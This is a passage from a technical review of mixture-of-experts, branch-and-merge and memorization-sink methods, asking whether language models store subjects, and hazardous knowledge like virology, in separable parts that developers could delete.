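A model might divide its experts by subject if its router had to choose experts for a whole document at once. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing experts for each token often led them to specialize by syntax, while choosing them for a whole passage encouraged them to specialize by meaning.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, May 2026) tests a compromise in which the router still chooses experts for each token, but all tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool. In each layer, the router averages its probabilities over the document's tokens and puts the d highest-scoring experts in the pool. Each token then uses the experts in that pool that score highest for it. The method doesn't need subject labels, unlike earlier methods that train separate experts on data already divided by subject.

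EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always active, and each token uses 8. The researchers chose the pool size, d, at random for each document, because models trained with a fixed pool size did worse when later run with a different number of experts. They also balanced expert use across many documents. Balancing it within each micro-batch would have spread a document's tokens across more experts, which conflicts with the pool rule, and it made training unstable.

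EMO and a standard model with the same architecture were trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed by 50 billion in a final stage. Other versions were trained on only 130 billion tokens. The table shows scores with all experts available.

| Test | Standard, 1 trillion | EMO, 1 trillion | Standard, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
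| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

After 1 trillion tokens, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard model on every row of results except MMLU, although Wang, Bhagia and Min say that the two match. The shorter runs show the same pattern, so the gap is probably real, though small.

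The main experiment tested whether part of the model could handle a single subject on its own. For each subject, the researchers used example questions to find the experts with the highest average routing probability, kept those and discarded the rest. Keeping 25% of experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 point and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3, compared with about 10 and 15 points for the standard model. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts did not prevent the standard model's large drop. Random subsets of experts soon did no better than guessing as they got smaller, so EMO's result depends on keeping the right experts.

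These averages leave out the exams' "other" category, which covers miscellaneous subjects. In the shorter runs, small EMO subsets did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat those models overall. This would be expected if EMO's abilities are divided among groups of experts, because a mixed category requires several groups at once.

The researchers also grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by how the router treated them. The standard model's groups included prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting and US politics. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), an announcement from the research institute that released the model, gives the example of a health article. EMO puts almost all of the article's tokens in the health group, while the largest group in the standard model is possessives and definite articles.

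The pool rule makes each document's tokens use the same pool of experts, but it doesn't require documents on the same subject to share experts. EMO learned that sharing from the text. In the standard model, expert use had a similarity above 0.6 for most pairs of the 24 WebOrganizer topics. In EMO, the similarity was below 0.4, especially in later layers, and expert use was more similar between related topics than between unrelated ones.

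Web text therefore contains enough structure to form groups of experts by subject if training uses document boundaries. The standard model could have learned the same arrangement but didn't, so the ordinary training objective apparently does little to encourage it. Routing by type of word may work slightly better for general use, which would fit EMO's small losses in performance. The batch size used for balancing can't be the whole explanation. The standard model appears to have balanced expert use over the same large batches as EMO and still grouped tokens by word type, while OLMoE showed some specialization by subject despite balancing over micro-batches.

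Adding the pool rule late also had some effect. The researchers took the standard model after 1 trillion tokens and applied the rule only during the final 50 billion. The table shows scores on MMLU, where guessing would give 25.

| Experts kept | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the late version lost 3.5 points, compared with about 10 for the standard model. But routing patterns may be harder to change than this suggests. When Qiu and colleagues widened the balancing batch a tenth of the way through training, perplexity improved only about half as much as when they used the wider batch from the start.

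### Keeping experts versus deleting them

EMO's tests kept the experts for a subject and discarded the rest, so they don't show whether deleting a subject's experts would remove hazardous knowledge. If a subset of 16 experts answers biology questions well, those experts and the attention heads, which every subset retains, are together sufficient for biology. But the discarded experts may contain much of the same biology, so a model without the 16 might still answer many of the same questions. The failure of small random subsets doesn't rule this out, because they may have lost the ability to process language at all.

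Disabling each subject's experts in turn and measuring the damage to performance on every subject would settle whether the experts are divided by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could restrict access to biomedical experts where misuse is a risk, but they leave this to future work.

EMO's groups are also much broader than virology. The router chooses pools based on a document's overall content. A paper on making a virus more dangerous shares most of its content with other virology papers, so the router would probably choose similar pools for both kinds of paper, unless the developer assigned the hazardous documents to their own module.

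## Can models trained on separate domains match one trained on everything?

A developer can also divide the documents in advance and train a separate expert, or a whole separate model, on each group. This tests how separable the domains are. If two domains had nothing in common, a model trained on one would perform just as well in that domain without seeing the other, so any drop in performance from separate training suggests that the domains share something useful.

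Two models trained on separate domains can match a joint one even when the domains have a great deal in common, because each model learns its own copy of English grammar and everything else both domains need. The two models also have more parameters in total, so the domains compete less for capacity. Separate training wins when this dedicated capacity helps more than learning from the other domain's data would have.

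### From separate experts to separate models

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text: newswire sentences, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. During training, all of a document's tokens went to the expert that matched its label. The domains shared only the parameters outside the MLPs, such as the attention heads.

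Each DEMix model trained for about 48 hours on the same number of processors as its dense counterpart. With 125 million parameters in use per token, DEMix had an average perplexity of 18.4 on the eight domains, compared with 19.9 for a dense model that saw equal amounts of each. With 1.3 billion in use, DEMix no longer had an advantage (13.8 against 13.6), even though it had 7 billion parameters in total. Compared with a dense model trained on the unbalanced data, DEMix had lower perplexity on reviews (12.6 against 14.0) but higher perplexity on news (13.3 against 12.5) and Reddit (30.6 against 28.4). The researchers suggest that domains that overlap heavily with others gain more from shared parameters.

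They recovered some of this loss by mixing experts. As the model read a text, it weighted each expert by

P(domain j | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | domain j) × P(domain j)

Suppose there are only two experts, both equally likely at the start, and the medical expert gives the text so far nine times the probability that the legal expert does. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1. Mixing the experts lowered the larger model's average to 13.4. But a dense model also reached 13.4 when each passage began with a token naming its domain, so at this size, labeling the domain helped about as much as giving it separate parameters.

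In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) spent half the training budget on one seed model that saw all eight domains, then made eight copies and trained each completely separately on one domain. To predict a token, they averaged the copies' predictions with weights like those in DEMix. The table shows perplexities for models with 1.3 billion parameters per expert and the same number of training updates. The new domains are eight kinds of text that none of the models trained on.

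| Model | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| One dense model | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| DEMix | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Same, with no shared phase | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Same, with documents divided at random | 17.4 | 20.4 |

At equal training compute, the separate models outperformed the dense model by about 0.09 nats per token on the training domains. However, the eight copies have more parameters than the dense model, 10.4 billion in total. Using only the most suitable copy for each domain takes no more compute to run than the dense model, and it gave a perplexity of 13.8, which keeps about a third of the gain.

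In a larger test with 64 domains, a collection of small experts matched a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model using about 40% of its training compute.

### Meaningful and random divisions

The most useful control in these experiments divides the documents among the models at random. It has as many models and parameters as the division by domain, yet it did much worse than a single dense model. Having more models to average therefore can't explain the success of Branch-Train-Merge, which must depend on grouping similar documents together.

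The domains don't have to be labeled by humans. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, introduced c-BTM, which automatically clusters documents by the words they use. They started from OPT-1.3B, an existing open model, and trained one copy independently on each cluster. At inference, c-BTM combines the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies whose cluster centers are closer to the text.

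After training on a total of 84 billion tokens of web text, 32 models, each trained on one cluster of the text, had a combined perplexity of 13.00 (lower is better), compared with 13.82 for a dense model trained on the same amount. Using only one of the 32 models for each text gave 13.55. Models trained on random clusters did worse than the dense model, and the gap grew with the number of clusters. On a different corpus with eight known sources, models trained on automatic clusters had a perplexity of 8.3, compared with 8.4 for models split by source label and 8.5 for a single model.

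These results show that training on documents from one group helps a model more with other documents in that group than training on randomly chosen documents does, but they do not show that the groups are independent. Copies trained on clusters with generic vocabulary, such as "just", "like" and "love", also did reasonably well on many other clusters, while copies trained on text about websites or phones did poorly elsewhere.

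Dividing a corpus into more clusters helps only up to a point. With 168 billion tokens, 16 clusters worked best. With more clusters, each copy of the model had too little text to train on.

### How much shared training comes first

Li and colleagues found that results varied little when the shared phase took between 20% and 80% of the budget, and were best at about 40% to 60%. A shorter shared phase worked better on the training domains, and a longer one worked better on new domains. Copies that skipped the shared phase still beat the dense model on their own domains. Each of these copies must have learned general English from its own documents, and this duplication makes the success of separate training hard to interpret.

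The researchers also concluded that the content of the shared phase mattered little, because even a seed model trained only on JavaScript led to better results than dense training. Results from their smallest models cast doubt on this conclusion. Averaged over all 16 domains, perplexity after the JavaScript phase was 22.0, better than the dense model's 22.7 but worse than the 20.8 for copies that had no shared phase. A seed trained on all eight domains lowered it to 20.0, so a shared phase evidently helps only if the model learns something in it that is useful for the domains.

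More recent work treats the length of the shared phase as a quantity to calculate. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, divided web text into 16 clusters and trained models with 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters. If D is the number of shared tokens, D′ the number each copy then gets, and K the number of domains, splitting starts to pay when

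|∂L/∂D′| > K × |∂L/∂D|

Each token used for shared training helps every domain a little. A token used for specialized training helps only one domain, so with 16 domains it must lower that domain's loss more than 16 times as fast as a shared token would to be worth the compute.

According to their fitted law, larger models need more shared training before splitting helps. The best number of shared tokens rises with the total token budget, but more slowly than the budget itself. They estimate that at large budgets, a single model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the split models. Much of that advantage probably comes from capacity, because 16 copies can store far more than one model the size of a single copy.

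In a smaller experiment to separate facts from skills, the same researchers trained a tiny transformer to memorize two lists of 80,000 invented names and phone numbers. Even when the lists had no entries in common and training time was short, accuracy was highest if the model spent 20% to 40% of its training on both lists before splitting. The benefit probably came from learning a skill both lists required, matching a name to a string of digits. With a longer shared phase, accuracy fell because one model couldn't hold both lists.

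Branching after a shared phase therefore tests only whether models can learn the remaining, domain-specific material separately. The shared phase may already have taught the model most of what the domains have in common, and every copy keeps that knowledge. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* applied the method to languages in 2024 and found further gains from branching in several rounds that followed language families. By analogy, a virology model might branch from a biology model instead of a general one, but every model branched from the biology model would then share its knowledge of biology.

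### Putting the experts back together

Averaging the copies' parameters into one model takes the least compute of the ways to recombine them, but it is the least reliable. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues got a perplexity of 18.0 on the training domains with a plain average, 13.4 when they weighted each copy by its relevance to the text, and 13.0 when they mixed the copies' predictions instead. Without a shared training phase, averaging produced perplexities in the thousands, even though all the copies had started from the same random weights. This was presumably because neurons in the same position had developed different functions.

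In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, then combined them into a mixture-of-experts model. They averaged only the attention layers and other shared parts, and kept the copies' MLPs as separate experts, with the original model's MLP as a fourth. Finally, they trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens so that its router learned to choose two experts per token.

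Complete separation looked less attractive once researchers were testing larger models on skills as well as perplexity. Mixing the copies' predictions, as Branch-Train-Merge does, gave an average score of 43.4, below the 44.5 of a dense model trained on all the data, though the copies did not go through the final joint training phase. Branch-Train-MiX scored 47.9. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly from the start of the extra training, the closest comparison at equal compute, scored 47.3. Most of Branch-Train-MiX's advantage over the dense model therefore came from its architecture, and very little came from training the experts separately.

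Training a copy on mathematics raised its score on HumanEval, the programming test, from 12.8 to 25.0, but training a copy on code lowered its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 14.7 to 12.0 and halved its score on a trivia test. After the joint phase, the experts no longer matched their domains closely. Without load balancing, the router relied on the mathematics expert and almost never used the code expert. When load balancing was added, the code expert became the most used for both mathematics and code.

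*FlexOlmo*, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), removed the need for joint training on everyone's data. A public model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner then trained a copy of the model's MLPs, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens of their own data. The expert ran alongside the original MLPs, which were frozen along with the attention layers. Because every expert learned to work with the same frozen model, the experts could work with one another. Without this step, the average score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

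A little router training on public data raised FlexOlmo's score from 46.7 to 47.8. Combining the separately trained models' predictions scored 43.4, and simply averaging their parameters scored 39.6. A jointly trained mixture-of-experts model scored 46.3 with the same compute as FlexOlmo but only half the data, because joint training took about twice as much compute per token. With the same data and twice the compute, it scored 51.5. So FlexOlmo matched joint training when compute was equal, but scored lower when both used the same data.

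BAR, a successor, extends this approach to the later stages of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added experts for mathematics, code, using software tools, and safety (refusing harmful requests) to a finished 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the attention layers frozen throughout no longer worked well, so they let these layers change in the last stage and averaged the results. BAR scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a dense model retrained through the later stages on all the data at once. Simply averaging whole models after extended training on separate domains gave a score of 6.5.

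Both newer systems fall furthest behind joint training on code. On programming tests, FlexOlmo scored 17.3, while a model trained jointly on the same data scored 27.0. BAR scored 49.9, and the fully retrained model scored 59.6. Merging explains some of FlexOlmo's loss, since its code expert alone scored 22.4, but little of BAR's, since its code expert alone scored only 50.4. The remaining gap fits the evidence from Branch-Train-MiX and Hamidieh and colleagues' scaling laws that training on mathematics makes a model better at code. Differences in the training recipes could also contribute.

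### Removing an expert

A model with separate experts allows a cleaner deletion test than an ordinary model, because the developer knows which expert was trained on each domain. In the smallest DEMix model, Gururangan and colleagues found that disabling a domain's expert raised perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average. A model retrained without the domain scored 30.6, so disabling the expert produced about 83% of the increase caused by never training on the domain. They warn that the shared attention layers may still hold some of the removed material.

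Branch-Train-Merge shows that the shared training phase can leave knowledge of a domain in the other domains' copies of the model. Removing a domain's copy raised perplexity on that domain from 17.2 to 26.6 when the seed model had been trained on all eight domains, and from 17.7 to 29.6 when it had been trained only on Wikipedia. Neither of these studies reported how removal affected the other domains.

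Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo. The model got worse at writing news, and its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. But the public model, whose training data left out pages classified as news, already scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, so there was little improvement for the deletion to remove. Mathematics would be a more demanding test, because the public model scored 8.2 on it and FlexOlmo scored 48.5.

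Morrison and colleagues added BAR's experts one at a time and tested every domain after each step. This produces something close to a damage matrix, except that experts are added rather than removed. The table shows the change in score, calculated from their results.

| Expert added | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +34.3 | +8.4 | −4.3 | +18.2 |
| Code | +0.6 | +27.9 | −1.1 | +2.9 |
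| Tool use | −2.0 | +0.2 | +25.9 | +2.5 |
| Safety | −0.3 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +19.1 |

The diagonal entries are large and most others are small. The exceptions are in the first row, where the mathematics expert also improved code and safety. Its training included general instruction data, which may explain the gain in safety. The order in which the experts were added also matters, since a code expert added first might have received credit for some of the skills that the mathematics expert brought. Still, the pattern is much closer to that of a specialized network than the subject matrices from ordinary dense models are, although it exists because the researchers chose the domains and assigned the data.

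### The cost of choosing domains in advance

Wang, Bhagia and Min, whose EMO model forms its own groups of experts, object that domain labels are ambiguous and hard to obtain, carry human biases, and make a model harder to apply to new domains. Early results from DEMix support part of this. When limited to one expert per document, DEMix did worse than dense training on web pages, news and Reddit. On new domains, its best single expert had a perplexity of 21.1, compared with 17.1 for a balanced dense model.

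Combining experts flexibly overcomes much of the objection. Mixing DEMix's experts lowered the 21.1 to 17.0, and c-BTM needed no labels. FlexOlmo can use different experts for each token and layer, so a page about drug patents isn't confined to either medicine or law. One remaining drawback is size, since every new domain adds another full set of MLPs. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces this growth by allowing some experts to be low-rank, with far fewer parameters.

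Combining experts flexibly could, however, make it harder for a developer to delete knowledge by removing an expert. DEMix had no expert for research papers on COVID-19, so it handled them by combining the experts for medical papers, news articles and newswire sentences. A model without its virology expert could likewise combine its remaining experts to handle virology. Li and colleagues note that the effect of removing an expert may depend on how much its domain overlaps with the others, and virology overlaps heavily with the rest of biology and medicine.

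## Do rare subjects get capacity of their own?

Every domain in the experiments with separate experts had plenty of training text, but hazardous subjects have very little. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens used to pretrain OLMo 2, a recent family of open models. Papers on making viruses more dangerous must be much rarer. A model might fail to learn this material, learn it with the units it uses for common subjects, or form separate units for it, which a developer could delete.

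### A sudden threshold

To find out when models learn rare facts, Gu and colleagues mixed web text with invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used to measure capacity. After training, they gave the model the start of a sentence about a person and counted its answer as correct only if it matched the fact exactly.

In one experiment, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, repeated many times. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, the models learned almost none of them. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero at a share of 30% and 80% at a share of 40%. Accuracy also depended on model size. At a fixed share, it stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose quickly to over 60% as size increased.

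Training for longer barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after 512 billion tokens, by which point it had processed each biography about 3,000 times. The model was large enough to hold the facts, but the web text was competing for the same capacity. At 48 bits per person, the biographies contain about 15 million bits, while a model of this size could hold about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

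### Capacity as a knapsack

Gu and colleagues compare this competition to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. A model with limited capacity gets the lowest average loss if each bit of capacity goes where it reduces the loss most. Storing one bit of a fact reduces the average loss by f, the fraction of predictions that depend on that fact. Web text has diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns take up the first bits. If the loss on web text falls with capacity C as A/C^α, one more bit spent on it reduces the loss by αA/C^(α+1). When rare facts make up a small part of the text, a fact is therefore worth learning only if

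f > αA / C^(α+1)

In a toy example with A = 1 and α = 0.5, the marginal gain from common text is 0.5 × C^(−1.5).

| Capacity C | Gain from one more bit on common text | Frequency at which a rare fact is worth learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000016 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million |

Raising capacity a hundredfold lowers the threshold a thousandfold. The example also shows why learning starts so suddenly. Suppose a rare subject consists of 50 bits of facts, each with a frequency of 1 in 2,000. The best model stores none of them until its capacity exceeds 100 bits. Every additional bit of capacity then goes to the rare subject, until the model stores all of it at 150 bits.

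To test the predicted power law, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and made the biographies 1% of the training text. For each model size, they found the threshold frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how quickly loss on web text fell with model size. With the measured exponent, a model 100 times as large would have a threshold about 1/200 as high.

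The threshold applies to how often each fact appears, so a model can fail to learn a subject that makes up a fair share of the text if the subject contains too many facts. In that case, removing some of the data can help. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only 56% of them and repeated those more often, its accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, its accuracy was near zero.

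This could help a developer who filters hazardous text, because a filter that misses some documents might still leave each hazardous fact too rare for the model to learn. But a larger model has a lower threshold, so it might learn facts that a smaller model trained on the same filtered text did not. Testing a filter only on small models could therefore overstate how well it works for larger ones.

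There is also some indirect evidence that models don't divide their capacity between subjects in fixed proportions. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The largest model's improvement over the smallest was 2.4 times the medium model's on mathematics, and 4.3 times on general knowledge. If the proportions were fixed, these ratios should be similar, provided that loss falls with capacity at similar rates in both subjects, which the researchers assume.

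### Real facts are less orderly

Real subjects contain facts of very different frequencies, which should blur the threshold. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked whether the references were real and accurate. For the 16 dense models, the researchers fitted

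quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation.

Scores rose gradually with model size. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on rural dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. The gradual rise is compatible with each fact having its own threshold of model size for recall, because larger models recalled less-cited papers. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

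Individual facts don't follow a strict frequency threshold either. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts in natural text during pretraining. Between consecutive checkpoints, models learned about 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

Rarity alone doesn't make a fact unlearnable. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that a linear model with more features than training examples can learn certain features that appear only once, and can make good predictions when several of them appear together for the first time. This model has a weight for every feature, so features don't compete for space as they do in a language model. But if a language model has room for scattered hazardous facts, it may also be able to combine them in ways that no training document did.

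### Full, partial or no capacity

A model can learn a subject without storing it separately. The knapsack theory counts how many bits a model spends on a subject, but it doesn't specify which neurons hold those bits. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied how features share a network's dimensions. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

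Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon from the toy models of superposition, each of the five features has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 0.4, so their capacities add up to the two available dimensions.

The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the best solution, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if it matters too little to the loss, and a full dimension if it matters enough.

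The range in between depends on how rarely features are active. In their main example, a network with too few neurons has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Let v be a feature's weight in that sum, λ the weight at which a feature earns a full dimension, and k the kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually zero but occasionally large. If k is above 3, a feature gets

- no capacity if v is below 2λ/(k − 1)
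- partial capacity if v is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ
- a full dimension if v is above λ

If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, k is 1.8/p. When features are active 30% of the time, k is 6, and a feature shares dimensions if its weight is between 40% and 100% of λ. When features are active 1% of the time, k is 180, and the range widens to between 1% and 100%. When features are active more than 60% of the time, none share dimensions.

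All the features in this model are equally rare, so the model doesn't directly describe one rare subject among many common ones. But a rare subject usually contributes little to the average loss, which would give it a low weight, so the model suggests that the subject would get partial capacity or none.

Even a feature with a full dimension may not have its own neuron, because rotating all the directions together leaves every feature's capacity Cᵢ the same. In that case, a developer could delete the feature's direction without disturbing the other features, but could not do the same by deleting neurons.

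### What ordinary training does with rare text

Language models have neurons that matter especially for rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, replaced the activity of each neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models with its average and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large effect, and no such group appeared for common tokens. These neurons tended to be active together. Switching off single attention heads affected these neurons no more than switching off random heads did, so they don't seem to receive input through a dedicated route.

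The researchers conclude that these neurons are scattered and do not form a module, but the evidence is mixed. The neurons scored higher than random ones on a measure of clustering in all five models, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. Rare tokens also come from many subjects, so deleting these neurons would probably make a model worse at rare words in general, not just at virology.

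Experiments on memorized text provide more direct evidence about deletion. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In another version, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text, then switched those neurons off. One method removed the random strings with little harm to the model but did not work well on the ordinary stories. The other harmed the model more when removing the stories than when removing the strings.

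The likely reason is that a model can memorize an ordinary story by reusing what it has learned about language, which doesn't help with random tokens. The researchers prove that in a simplified linear network, gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that separates memorized text from general features. Similarly, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that in models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems, the connections used for correct reasoning appeared to be a subset of those used for the memorized answers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that in Pythia, the influences behind memorized text were spread across the model, with peaks in some regions, especially the lower layers.

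Hazardous virology is much more like the ordinary stories than like the random strings, so a model could learn it in the same way, by reusing features it already has for the rest of biology.

### Neurons that only some documents use

Ghosal and colleagues tried a strict form of gradient routing, in which repeated stories updated one set of neurons (the memorization neurons) and all other text updated another (the general neurons), but it did not solve this problem. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because its general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons also made the model worse on new stories, because the two sets had come to depend on each other during training.

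Their alternative, memorization sinks, keeps 70% of the neurons in each MLP active for all text and uses the remaining 30% as a pool of sinks. Each document has an identifier that always activates the same randomly selected sinks, while the others stay off. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

The design relies on a difference in how models learn general and specific information. Many documents reinforce a general pattern, such as a rule of grammar. Only one document reinforces a detail found nowhere else, and updates from other documents tend to erase the detail between repetitions. A document's sinks are active for fewer other documents than the always-on neurons are, so they retain the detail better. Once the sinks have learned it, training does little to store it in the always-on neurons too. The rest of the network also can't come to depend on any given sink, because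 each sink is often off during training.

With the sinks switched off, the small model did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorized them. The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text and repeated stories. In these models, switching off the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on memorized stories and on new ones. Much of the memorized text was gone, but some had evidently leaked into the always-on neurons.

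In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, the same researchers (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) adapted the design so that a developer can remove one source at a time. They call these models NULLs. They trained one with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every MLP had 500 always-on neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article's title determined which 100 sinks it used.

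An article therefore has its own combination of sinks, but no neurons of its own. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and two articles share an average of 1.25 of their 100 sinks in each layer.

To test removal, the researchers turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model assigned the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. To remove an article, they used the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The table shows the results, along with those for a model retrained without the article.

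| Type of fact | After switching sinks | After retraining without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Found in several articles | Still known | Still known |
| Found in one article, but possible to infer from others | Still known | Still known |
| Found in one article and not possible to infer | Mostly lost | Lost |

Two standard methods for removing knowledge from an ordinary trained model did much worse, damaging the model's knowledge of similar articles about as fast as they removed the target. The NULL averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

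In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues sorted web text into 5,000 groups by topic and added the Harry Potter books as another source. With the books' sinks turned off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model never trained on them. When the researchers trained both models on part of the books, the models learned the rest at about the same rate. An ordinary model that had supposedly forgotten the books recovered them within 10 training steps.

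These tests changed which sinks were active but left the parameters in place. A developer who releases a model's parameters would have to delete the sinks, because anyone who worked out the right combination could switch them back on. In the Wikipedia model, deleting one article's sinks would also remove 1.25% of every other article's sinks on average, and deleting the sinks of 100 articles would remove about 72% of the pool. The experiments did not test this kind of deletion. The overlap would be a smaller problem for a developer who wanted to remove only a few hazardous subjects, each treated as one source.

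Separate parameters can also help a model learn rare facts. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), the training software sorts documents into nested groups by similarity and gives each group a block of parameters that only its documents use. For each document, the model combines its shared parameters with the blocks for the matching groups. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number for 17% of the chemical elements that appear least often in the training text. Adding blocks equal to about 10% of the model's size raised this to 83%.

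The researchers think the ordinary model fails because it forgets rare facts when updates from unrelated documents overwrite them. Under the knapsack theory, the cause would instead be competition for capacity. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the blocks both protect rare facts from unrelated updates and add capacity. The model uses only a few blocks at a time, but together they contain more parameters than the model itself.

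Ordinary pretraining has no such protection. Every document can update every neuron in a dense model, and a mixture-of-experts router usually doesn't reserve experts for a particular source.

Even with this protection, what a developer can remove depends on how they define the sources. In a NULL, a fact that appears in several sources is supposed to collect in the always-on neurons. That is useful for ordinary biology, which the developer wants to keep. But if ten papers describe the same dangerous technique and are treated as separate sources, the technique will probably survive the removal of any one of them. To remove it, the developer would have to group all ten into one source before training.

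## Can hazardous knowledge be separated from the benign knowledge around it?

Grouping every paper on a dangerous technique into one source helps only if the model learns the technique from those papers. If the model could infer it from ordinary biology, removing the papers would achieve little.

One hypothesis is that a hazardous capability combines benign skills with a narrow body of specific knowledge that has few harmless uses. Legitimate work also needs the benign skills, such as reading scientific papers, knowing how cells work or following what a program does. If this is right, a developer can hope to find separate units only for the specific knowledge. Even those units may be partly mixed with the parent science, as in the earlier example of a specialty that never appears without it.

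Data filtering can test the hypothesis, because a model trained without the hazardous text still learns the shared skills from everything else. A simple measure is how much of an ordinary model's advantage over guessing disappears:

share lost = (full − filtered) / (full − chance)

If an ordinary model scores 45% on a test of the hazardous subject, a filtered model scores 30% and guessing scores 25%, the share lost is 15 of the ordinary model's 20 points above guessing, or 75%. A share near zero would mean that the filtered model had learned nearly everything the test requires from the rest of the corpus.

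The measure shows how much the ability depends on the withheld text, which a developer who wants to remove the ability needs to know. A large share doesn't mean that the remainder is large, because a question may take years of general biology to understand but only one obscure fact to answer, and a model without that fact can only guess.

### Withholding text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on topics close to biological weapons but safe to publish.

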